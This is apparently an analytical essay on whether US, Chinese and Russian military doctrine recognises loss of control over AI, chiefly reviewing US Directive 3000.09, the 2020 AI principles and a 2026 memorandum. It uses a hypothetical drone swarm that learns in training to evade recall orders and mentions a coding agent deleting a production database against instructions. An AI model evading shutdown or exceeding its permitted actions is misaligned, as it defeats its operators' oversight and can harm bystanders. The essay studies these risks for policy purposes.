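# Whether US, Chinese and Russian Military Doctrine Acknowledges Loss of Control over AI

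## What counts as military doctrine, and what counts as loss of control

Military doctrine is the set of principles that armed forces teach about how to fight. The US, Chinese and Russian armed forces all intend to use artificial intelligence in weapons that choose their own targets, software that sorts sensor data, and systems that suggest to commanders what to do next. Loss of control occurs when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. It is hard to establish whether the three militaries acknowledge this danger, partly because "doctrine" means something different in each country, and partly because soldiers and AI researchers mean different things by "loss of control".

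Whether military doctrine acknowledges loss of control matters most for arms control. A state that does not recognise a danger has little reason to negotiate about it, and even less to accept limits that put it at a disadvantage. Recognising the danger makes agreement possible, but does not make it likely. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia called human control over AI weapons an important constraint but saw no convincing reason for any new restriction on them.

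### Who stands behind a text

American doctrine in the strict sense is public. In *Joint Doctrine Publications*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as the fundamental principles that guide US forces toward a common objective. Since January 2019 they have qualified this by saying that doctrine is official advice and that the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations. A commander could therefore consider any warning about AI in a joint manual and decide not to follow it.

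Policy directives are more binding. The central one for AI weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which a deputy secretary of defense approved and which applies to every part of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Strictly speaking, the directive is policy, as is much of what people loosely call American doctrine on autonomous weapons.

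Laws rank above the directives. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three that concern the directive or the weapons it covers. The department must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. These provisions make it hard for the department to change its approach without Congress knowing, but they do not ban any weapon.

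Chinese doctrine is harder to identify. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has no single term for "doctrine", as the China specialist David Finkelstein (2021) explains in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine*. Its officers speak of operations regulations, operational methods and operations laws. In November 2020 the state news agency Xinhua announced that the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body at the head of the armed forces, had issued new guidelines on joint operations, the first update in 20 years. The commission did not publish the text. Finkelstein worked from 37 articles about it, most of which repeated the same official wording, and he advised readers not to expect to see the original.

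Outsiders therefore read mostly discussion of the doctrine. The most authoritative venue for it is the *PLA Daily*, the commission's newspaper. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026) writes that nothing appears in the newspaper without institutional authorisation. Lim treats its articles as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to and does not infer from them what any officer privately believes.

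Military journals carry less authority than doctrine. Officers, defence engineers and academics write the articles, and no soldier has to follow their recommendations. Chinese journals are still subject to official control. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* reports that PLA regulations on military theory cover content and publication procedures. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, from the German institute SWP, goes further and treats Chinese analyses and media reports mainly as ways of communicating with the party leadership or on its behalf.

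Procurement documents offer a check on this material. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of PLA requests for proposals. Such requests show what an army wants to buy, with less rhetoric, but they are a poor source of evidence about what it fears.

Russia, by contrast, has an official document titled Military Doctrine. In the version the president approved on 25 December 2014, the Russian Federation (2014) defines the doctrine as a system of officially adopted state views on armed defence and the preparations for it. The *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022) lists its four parts as general provisions, military risks and threats, military policy, and economic support for defence. The document is therefore closer to a national defence policy than to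 a manual, and is unlikely to contain rules for shutting down a drone. The more relevant text is a concept for developing and using AI weapons, which the armed forces adopted in 2022. The Russian Federation's UN submission mentions this concept in a single sentence that gives its title and year.

All three governments also produce diplomatic papers. Many of these go to the expert group of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2017. These are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states still dispute the definition. A diplomatic paper sets out the position of the whole state, and only in papers of this kind can the three countries be compared directly on the same subject. But governments write them for other governments, and militaries don't use them to train personnel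 such as drone operators.

The comparison is therefore uneven. Anyone can see what the American directive omits, but if a rule doesn't appear in the public Chinese or Russian record, it may not exist or it may be secret.

### Four ways to lose control of a swarm

Militaries use the phrase "loss of control" for several things that have little to do with AI, so a search for it will return many American results, most of them about something else. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that US defence documents use it for an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control. In its proposed principles on autonomous weapons, CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists "loss of control of the system" alongside unintended engagements as something to keep improbable.

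AI researchers usually mean something larger by loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". These scenarios include people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold, requiring only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

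These definitions differ widely. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This is arguably loss of control under the European wording, but not under the "no clear path" wording, because people easily regained control. The broader European wording is more sensible for military purposes, because a weapon that is out of its operators' control for only ten minutes could start a war in that time.

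Even so, "loss of control" is too broad a term for comparing texts, because a military can recognize one form of it and miss another. A hypothetical case helps distinguish the forms. Forty armed drones patrol a strait with orders to watch the shipping, keep hostile craft away from a convoy route, and attack any that threaten it.

The US Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or things that commanders and operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. For example, a drone might sink a fishing boat because its image-recognition software mistook the boat's winch for a missile launcher. The cause can be ordinary, such as a coding error, jamming, a decoy, a tired operator or a situation that nobody had thought to test.

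Now suppose the software recognises every vessel correctly. Several drones close in on a foreign frigate to identify it, as instructed. The frigate's automated defences classify the approach as an attack run and shoot two down. The remaining drones follow a self-protection rule and fire back. Both navies have casualties before either admiral is awake. Each side's machines worked as designed, but their interaction caused unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows in scope or violence without a deliberate decision by either side.

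In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Jacob Stokes (2024) describes a mechanism in which one state uses an autonomous system in a way the other regards as provocative. He adds two mechanisms that don't require an armed drone. AI tools can shorten the time leaders have for a decision, and they can feed bad information into it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET's researchers say that if a military relies on AI to interpret world events, a gesture meant to calm a crisis has to pass through the software before any person considers it.

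After the frigate incident, the navy changes its rules so that an officer must approve every attack. The system sends her a proposal every ninety seconds, each with a confidence score and a countdown. She cannot check the sensor data in that time, and the scores have been right so far, so she approves every proposal. This is erosion of human control, in which people keep the formal decision but approve what a machine proposes because they lack time or understanding. It is the military version of what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls passively ceding control. It is also the hardest of these dangers to see from outside, because the records show that a human approved every strike.

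Misalignment can arise from the way AI systems are trained. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The software tries out actions in simulation, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. The score only approximates what the navy wants. Suppose the engineers reward the swarm for every hour in which no unidentified vessel enters the zone. In simulation, recall orders sometimes cut a patrol short and lower its score. Patrols that happen to be behind an island and out of radio contact when the recall comes score higher. After enough training, the swarm tends to drift behind the island whenever a recall is likely.

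Nobody programmed that, and an inspection would find no fault, because the sensors work and the code runs as written. The system is misaligned, which means only that it pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. Stix and colleagues instead count misalignment as one type of malfunction and call the other type "pure malfunctions". Their more important point is that solving one would not solve the other. A perfectly aligned swarm could still sink the fishing boat because of a coding error.

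Misalignment differs from other malfunctions because it can give a system an incentive to resist control. A faulty sensor is as likely to make a drone easier to recall as harder, but a system pursuing almost any unintended goal benefits from avoiding interruption, because it cannot pursue the goal once interrupted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that today's AI systems have already used their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios.

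These four risks overlap. Unintended engagement and unintended escalation are outcomes, misalignment is a cause, and erosion of control is a condition in which any of the others is harder to catch. A misaligned swarm could sink a fishing boat, for example, which would also be an unintended engagement. This makes military texts harder to interpret, because rules against hitting the wrong target will cover some misaligned behaviour even if the people who wrote them had never heard of misalignment.

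### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers mostly describe control by a person's position relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service matches the three standard phrases for this position to the American categories.

A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Americans call this semi-autonomous, and it includes "fire and forget" missiles that home in by themselves after launch. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets on its own while an operator watches and can halt it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no further intervention once someone has activated it. The directive's glossary counts operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, so a weapon the Americans call "autonomous" may well have a human supervising it. The *PLA Daily* uses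 the same three phrases and, Lim reports, describes commanders as handing over bounded autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene.

Phrases such as "in the loop" describe a person's place in a decision process but not whether the person understands the decision. An officer who approves a strike every ninety seconds is in the loop by any definition, even if that is too little time to understand what they are approving.

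The usual safeguard is a way to stop the machine, and the US and Russia at least partly agree on this. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate system functions, and Russia wants control systems to allow partial or complete deactivation. A stop button is a good safeguard against an unintended engagement, such as a drone turning toward a fishing boat, provided that someone notices the mistake in time and the radio link holds.

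A stop button does less against the other dangers. Using it on one's own swarm would not stop the frigate, and the officer with the countdown already has one but sees no reason to press it.

Misalignment is a harder problem, because the button works only if someone sees that the behaviour is wrong and the command takes effect, and training may have weakened both conditions. In its AI principles, the department asks for the ability to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". But the unintended behaviour of the swarm behind the island looks like a poor radio connection, and the swarm has learned to miss the recall order that would correct it.

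Stop buttons can still work against misaligned systems. A timer that cuts the engines after six hours, on a circuit the software cannot reach, would bring the drones down whatever they had learned. The deciding factor is whether the designers expected the system to resist being stopped. If they planned only for a broken machine, they had no reason to put the cut-off out of the software's reach.

### What it takes to acknowledge a risk

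Nearly every military text on AI mentions danger in passing, so a mention alone shows little. A stricter test is whether a text names the risk, explains what causes it, and requires anyone to do something about it.

The American directive passes on unintended engagement because it defines the term, lists the causes of the failures that lead to it, and orders testing to reduce those failures. An entry can also pass in part. CSET studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many expressed misgivings about AI that is not trustworthy enough for war, including fears that it could start or escalate conflicts, kill civilians and fire on friendly forces. These articles name the risk and give a cause, but they cannot set a requirement because journal authors have no power to issue one. Journals can show that people around the PLA know of a danger, but only an official text,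 quite possibly a secret one, could show that the PLA has acted on it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, which offer a civilian comparison. Naver, a South Korean internet company, lists loss of control among the risks it covers and commits not to deploy systems it rates as high risk, so it both names the risk and attaches a consequence to it. The report adds that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Military directives call for the same caution, because the test covers written commitments and does not show whether an institution follows them.

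Translation can distort the result. The title of the PLA's 2020 guidelines contains the word *gangyao*, which Finkelstein says could equally well be translated as "essentials", "outline" or "compendium", each suggesting a different degree of authority. American, Chinese and Russian authors also differ in how they use "controllability", roughly the ability to monitor a system and correct or stop it, so a shared word in an English translation is weak evidence of a shared idea.

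Selecting sources is a larger problem, at least for China. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers. That is a respectable sample, but the literature is so large that a reader could find many articles expressing alarm or many expressing confidence, depending on which they looked for.

Lim gets around this by counting articles in a corpus of more than 145,000 from *PLA Daily*. The number that explicitly reserve the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But articles mentioning AI and related technology rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share containing this reassurance grew only from a little under 5 percent to about 6 percent. As Lim says, keyword counts show how often the newspaper frames a matter in a certain way, but they are no substitute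 for reading the articles.

Secrecy makes silence the hardest evidence to interpret. Lim found well over a hundred *PLA Daily* articles that discuss both AI and data integrity, but no author linked officers' falsification of reports under political pressure to the data that military AI will learn from. People in the PLA may not have seen the connection, or they may all have seen it and the editors cannot print it. Open sources do not settle which, so Lim treats the silence as evidence only of what the PLA allows itself to say. American silences should be treated the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

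## The US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2023

On 21 November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09, which sets US rules for autonomous weapons. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a line-by-line commentary on the directive, dates the start of the deep learning revolution to the same year. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text. The weapons described in that text are homing munitions, electronic jammers and defences against missile salvos, whose behaviour engineers had largely programmed by hand.

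The second version, issued on 25 January 2023, is longer (24 pages instead of 15) but differs little from the first. According to the news site Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and that the department had to reissue, update or cancel the old text after ten years anyway. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn 2023) also finds more clarification than change. That description fits the directive as a whole, but several of the small changes directly concern control.

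Both versions of the directive are meant to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. This purpose is narrower than keeping control of AI, because the harm they address is force used against the wrong target.

### Failures and their causes

The directive's glossary defines a failure as a loss of functions that the system should have, or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". The department's list of possible causes, which it describes as incomplete, includes human error, poor interaction between person and machine, malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It also includes enemy actions such as hacking, tampering with suppliers, jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals).

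The words "intended or designed" cover more than the drafters probably had in mind. Under this definition, the patrol swarm that learned to drift behind an island when a recall was likely would count as a failure, even though every part of it works. But the list of causes does not mention training, so it would not prompt an engineer to look for such behaviour. The 2023 list is almost word for word the same as the 2012 list and includes no new causes, despite a decade of developments in machine learning.

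In 2023 the department added that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It states explicitly that this does not mean never firing, which is at least candid, since no military could promise zero errors. The directive sets no figure for acceptable levels, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

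The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles or autonomous cyber capabilities. An AI agent that breaks into enemy networks is therefore exempt, although it is much more like the systems that AI researchers worry about than a homing missile is. The directive also does not bind the CIA, as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out.

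### The safeguards

The first safeguard requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this phrase unchanged in 2023. Scharre calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and says changing it would have been very significant.

The phrase does not require a human to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, and then let the weapon select the targets. In 2021 General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said that a lethal effect against a person required a human in the decision, and thought this was well within current policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects him, explaining that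 the directive contains no such requirement and does not ban autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025) was still correcting the same mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published after the White House ordered an update of the directive in 2026, notes that the standard of "appropriate" judgment has no formal or agreed definition. The US mission to the United Nations had already responded to this criticism in 2016, saying the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

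This argument has some merit. A gun that defends a base against incoming rockets has seconds to fire, while a planned air strike may allow days, so a single rule would not suit both. But a flexible standard can still have a minimum, and Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, proposes one in *The End of the Loop* (2026). He argues that human control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape what the system does. Most earlier definitions also required an ability to intervene, which he thinks is unrealistic given the weapons that states already use. The United States has repeatedly rejected "meaningful human control" as an international standard, partly because of that presumed requirement. DiNapoli's definition drops the requirement, which makes the 2016 reply look less complete. The reply explains why the level of judgment must vary, but not why it needs no minimum.

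The directive requires every system to pass rigorous checks of its hardware and software and then realistic trials against opponents who adapt. In 2012 these measures had to "ensure" that the weapon worked as anticipated, but since 2023 they have had to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The newer wording is also more accurate for trained systems, because testers can try only a small share of the situations a weapon might meet.

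Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed. The 2012 text attributed such behaviour to the effects of complex environments on the system. The 2023 text gives no cause, so it could also cover behaviour that arises in training. Another new requirement is to show, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Once the weapon is in service, the department also requires monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

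These additions are useful, but the department also keeps older methods that suit trained systems poorly. It still asks testers to examine each new "operating state" and any change to the "state transition matrix", which sets out how a system can move from one state to another. Engineers can draw up such a matrix for software that they wrote as a set of modes, but a neural network does not come with a list of its modes. Fast reprogramming also carries a risk, because each round of retraining can introduce behaviour that did not appear in earlier tests.

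The 2012 version also required weapons to complete an engagement within the time that commanders and operators intended. The 2023 version added a geographic area and other relevant constraints. Scharre reads this as barring the department from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so another AI system cannot provide that input.

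In the strait, this rule would make a drone break off or ask for instructions if its target fled beyond the patrol zone. The rule works well as long as the software correctly recognises that the drone has reached a limit. The department does not require a separate mechanism, such as a timer on its own circuit, to enforce the limit if the software fails. It does require protection against tampering, but that is meant to stop human interference rather than software failure.

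The 2023 directive dropped one safeguard of this kind. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets if they lost their radio link. The 2023 version partly covers the same risk, because any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets now counts as autonomous and may need high-level approval. But the directive no longer sets a design rule for lost links, and at best leaves the matter to reviewers.

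### Senior review and the ways around it

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check the safeguards described above, the weapon's legality, and the risk to people and things that are not targets. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not specify whether retraining a network on new data is a substantial change.

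Many weapons are exempt from the review because they are semi-autonomous, although they still have to meet the testing and design standards. Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous can depend on how narrowly an operator has to select its targets. The 2023 text lets the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks.

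The directive also exempts from review certain defensive weapons that fire on equipment, not people, under an operator's supervision. In 2012 this exemption covered only the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Scharre explains that the weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. In 2023 the department extended the exemption to networked weapons that defend a base from somewhere else. This may be the revision's most important change for loss of control, because a weapon can now skip the review even if nobody is close enough to walk over and cut its power. Cutting the power by hand works without relying on the weapon's software or a radio link. Breaking Defense notes that a networked weapon may keep firing when its remote operator can neither see nor give orders. That could save lives if an enemy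 jams the network before an attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot missile launchers did in 2003.

The department can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver from the deputy secretary together. Under the 2023 text, any one of the officials involved can request it. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons.

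It is unclear how much the review has been used. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required it, and by January 2023 the Pentagon was declining to comment on specific weapons. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said of the new version, "It's not a policy of self-restraint", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Horowitz described its purpose in similar terms, saying that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. The directive also does not cover early research and field experiments, the stage that the most advanced American projects had reached at the time.

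### Control lost to whom?

The 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control" eleven times, but its glossary does not define it. Three passages refer to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which plainly means that someone else has captured the weapon. The other eight omit "to unauthorized parties", so read alone they could also describe a weapon that has stopped responding to its operators because of an internal cause.

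"Loss of control" in the directive is still better read as capture by unauthorized parties. The main policy section includes the words "to unauthorized parties" both times it uses the phrase. The annex on testing omits them but cites the paragraph where they appear, so its wording seems to be an abbreviation. The testing duties also support this reading. The office for developmental testing has to assess the risk of "loss of control of the system", while the office for operational testing has to minimise loss of control "to unauthorized parties". It would be strange for the department to want the first office to look for runaway weapons and the second to look only for hijacked ones.

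In 2023 the department removed the phrase entirely. Some passages now refer to unauthorised parties interfering with a system, and others refer only to failures. The old phrase probably never meant a system's own behaviour, so the change did not remove a danger that the department had once recognised. Scharre, who flags only the changes he considers most significant, does not comment on this one.

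The 2023 revision did remove one argument, though. Before it, a tester who found that the swarm avoided recall orders could have argued that the swarm violated eight passages about loss of control. Now the swarm fits badly into the directive's main categories, because no outsider has interfered with it and it has not fired at the wrong target. The new explanation of minimising failures measures them only by unintended engagements. The tester would have to rely on the requirement to correct "unintended system behaviors", which does cover the swarm but appears only in the checks before a weapon enters service.

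### Switching off a system that misbehaves

The broadest American language on AI that behaves in unintended ways is in a different text, the five AI principles the department adopted in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced the principles, which cover both combat and non-combat uses. "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for the AI. "Equitable" means that the department takes steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that staff understand the technology and can audit it, and "reliable" means that the AI has well-defined uses and is tested within them.

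The fifth principle, "governable", is the most relevant to loss of control. It commits the department to building AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to having the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not specify what causes the behaviour, so it applies equally to a coding error, deception by an enemy and a goal the system learned in training.

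The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, had recommended an earlier version of the principles in October 2019. Its *AI Principles* called for "human or automated" deactivation of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The board added "human or automated" late because some members thought the original wording left too much to chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. An automated cut-off could act when people were too slow or had not noticed a problem. The department's final text omits both "human or automated" and "escalatory". General Shanahan of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center attributed most of the differences to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020).

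The edit may have changed little legally, since unwanted escalation is still unintended behaviour. But the adopted wording does not prompt engineers to consider escalation or automatic cut-offs, as the board's wording would have.

At first it was unclear how the principles related to the weapons directive. The 2023 version settled this by including them and requiring AI in weapons to be consistent with them. It also required several officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice, which implies that this work was unfinished three years after their adoption. Without such requirements, there is no clear basis for finding that a contractor's system is not governable.

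The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which the department issued in June 2022, was supposed to fill that gap. Breaking Defense describes it as an attempt to turn the principles into evaluation criteria, research priorities and reusable code. The directive takes its definition of "robust AI" from the pathway, and requires designers to use such AI so that weapons work in real conditions and withstand attacks and spoofing. Robustness does not ensure that a system has the right goal, and it would make a swarm with the wrong goal pursue that goal more reliably.

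The directive requires the armed services to write doctrine that helps operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. A service publication such as the Air Force's 2025 doctrine note on AI could also discuss dangers that the directive leaves out. But doctrine is only advice, so such a note cannot add to the directive's requirements to test a weapon, limit it and submit it for review.

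### What the directive acknowledges

The exemptions and the waiver weaken the duty to prevent unintended engagements but do not remove it, so the directive still passes all three parts of the test for that danger.

Neither version of the directive mentions unintended escalation, so that risk fails the first part of the test. Kahn, writing before the 2023 update, thought the directive was also meant to reduce accidents that might lead to unintended conflict. It probably does have that effect, since an attack on the wrong ship could start a war. But it does nothing about cases in which every weapon works as designed, such as the encounter with the frigate.

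The 2023 revision made such an encounter easier to arrange by exempting some supervised weapons from senior approval. The exemption covers those that fire on equipment, including ships such as frigates, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels. Scharre notes that the attack need not be sudden or massed, as it must be under the exemption for crewed bases and ships. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which the article notes tend to have people inside, it could fight them without any senior official having approved the design.

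The directive requires testers to look for emergent behaviour and engineers to be able to correct unintended behaviour, and the principles require an off switch. These duties would help against a misaligned system, but the directive never describes a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it, or explains how training could produce one. The duties therefore rest on the assumption that a weapon will go wrong in ways people can observe and then fix. They do not include checking whether a system behaves differently when a recall is likely, or ensuring that the off switch works against a system that has learned to avoid it.

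The directive only partly addresses the erosion of human control. The department lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, and it requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, transparent feedback on the system's status, and technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. These rules would help the officer who has ninety seconds to judge each proposed attack. But the department sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of decisions one person may have to make. DiNapoli gives a real example of this time pressure, the Army's C-RAM gun, which detects and tracks incoming rockets and fires at them automatically once an operator authorises it. A former operator said that the role approaches the limits of what people can react to in the time available.

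The larger gap is in software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The directive covers software that finds or prioritises targets only if it is part of a weapon system, so it does not apply to the same software running on a computer at headquarters. DiNapoli takes his main example from Project Convergence, an Army-led technology demonstration in 2020. A ground station called TITAN gathered and combined data from many sources. A program called Prometheus searched the data for threats and produced coordinates, and another, FIRESTORM, matched each target with a weapon. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, pointed out that none of the three was a weapon system, so the directive did not govern them. Such tools also tend not to undergo the legal reviews that the United States conducts for new weapons.

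DiNapoli concludes that target-recommending software of this kind has no public-facing governance unless it sits inside a weapon. This slightly overstates the gap, because the department's five AI principles apply to all its AI, in combat and elsewhere. The principles are the nearest thing to an official answer to his criticism, but a weak one, because they don't include the weapons directive's test standards, limits on time and area, or senior reviews. Control is most likely to erode with this software, because it can produce targets faster than people can check them. Israel's Gospel, an AI system that recommends bombing targets to human analysts, helped its army assemble new targets faster than it could attack them. If the Pentagon built a similar system, Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior official to approve it before analysts began to rely on it.

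## How the United States rewrote its military AI policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI memorandum with an "any lawful use" rule for the department's contracts. A company that accepts the rule cannot forbid any lawful military use of its product. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, rejected the rule and refused to drop two contractual limits, which barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially shuts a company out of federal contracts. By September the dispute was in federal court, while many agencies kept using Claude (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Google, by contrast, had signed a classified agreement for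 "any lawful government purpose", with some restrictive language, according to an April Reuters report cited by Fudan University.

The dispute was about which people control an AI system, not about a system escaping everyone's control. But it largely explains what the White House wrote about control that summer.

### What "controllable" means in NSPM-11

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gives orders on AI to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies. Much of it is meant to speed up adoption, requiring agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay. Agencies must also ensure that all AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each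 of these four terms.

The first two qualities also appear in older policy. Reliable AI performs as required under given conditions, and robust AI maintains its performance outside the conditions it was designed for. Neither quality ensures that a system has the right goal.

NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring outcomes is useful because it might reveal that the drones in the patrol swarm kept missing recall orders, even though their sensors worked and their code was clean. The definition doesn't specify the corrective action, which could mean switching the system off or retraining it a month later. The Pentagon's 2020 principle that AI must be "governable" specifically requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system.

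Steerability is the more surprising term. The White House defines it as the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives", which is close to how AI researchers describe alignment. Training rewards what a system visibly does, and different internal goals can produce the same visible behaviour in every test. For example, a swarm that has learned to obey recalls will look identical to one that has learned to avoid them on any patrol where a recall is unlikely. Engineers who could only observe and correct outward behaviour would have to fix each problem separately. Shaping the system's internal goals would address the cause of those problems, but no one yet has a dependable way to do it.

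The definition is incomplete, though, because it requires an ability to shape the system but no evidence that the shaping worked. The swarm's engineers did shape its internal behaviour, but with a score that rewarded the wrong thing. A contractor could show that its model responds to retraining, call it steerable, and still deliver a misaligned weapon.

The White House may instead have used "steerable" mainly to mean that the customer's objectives override the manufacturer's. The government cannot shape the internal behaviour of a model that refuses a lawful military task because its maker trained it to refuse. This reading would fit the memorandum's ban on AI that embeds "ideological bias" and its release during the dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the standard more broadly in Nguyen and Horowitz, as AI that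 is steerable to the commander's intent and controllable when it drifts. The memorandum's wording supports both interpretations, and it gives no examples that would settle the matter.

The memorandum never mentions loss of control, misalignment, escalation, or AI that deceives its operators or resists correction. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from technical malfunctions and enemy attacks. It doesn't clearly cover the swarm behind the island, which has lost no data and performs excellently by the score it was trained on. The published text doesn't use the term again after defining it, although the classified annex that the memorandum calls for might.

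### The maker's off switch

NSPM-11 mentions disabling an AI system only once, where it requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz summarise this requirement as a ban on "kill switches" and read it as a direct answer to the Anthropic dispute.

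The military case for the clause is obvious, since no commander wants targeting software to stop working during a battle because a company has changed its terms of service. The clause also continues the thinking in the 2012 weapons directive, where "loss of control" meant that unauthorised people had captured a weapon. NSPM-11 in effect adds the weapon's supplier to those who might take control of it without authorisation.

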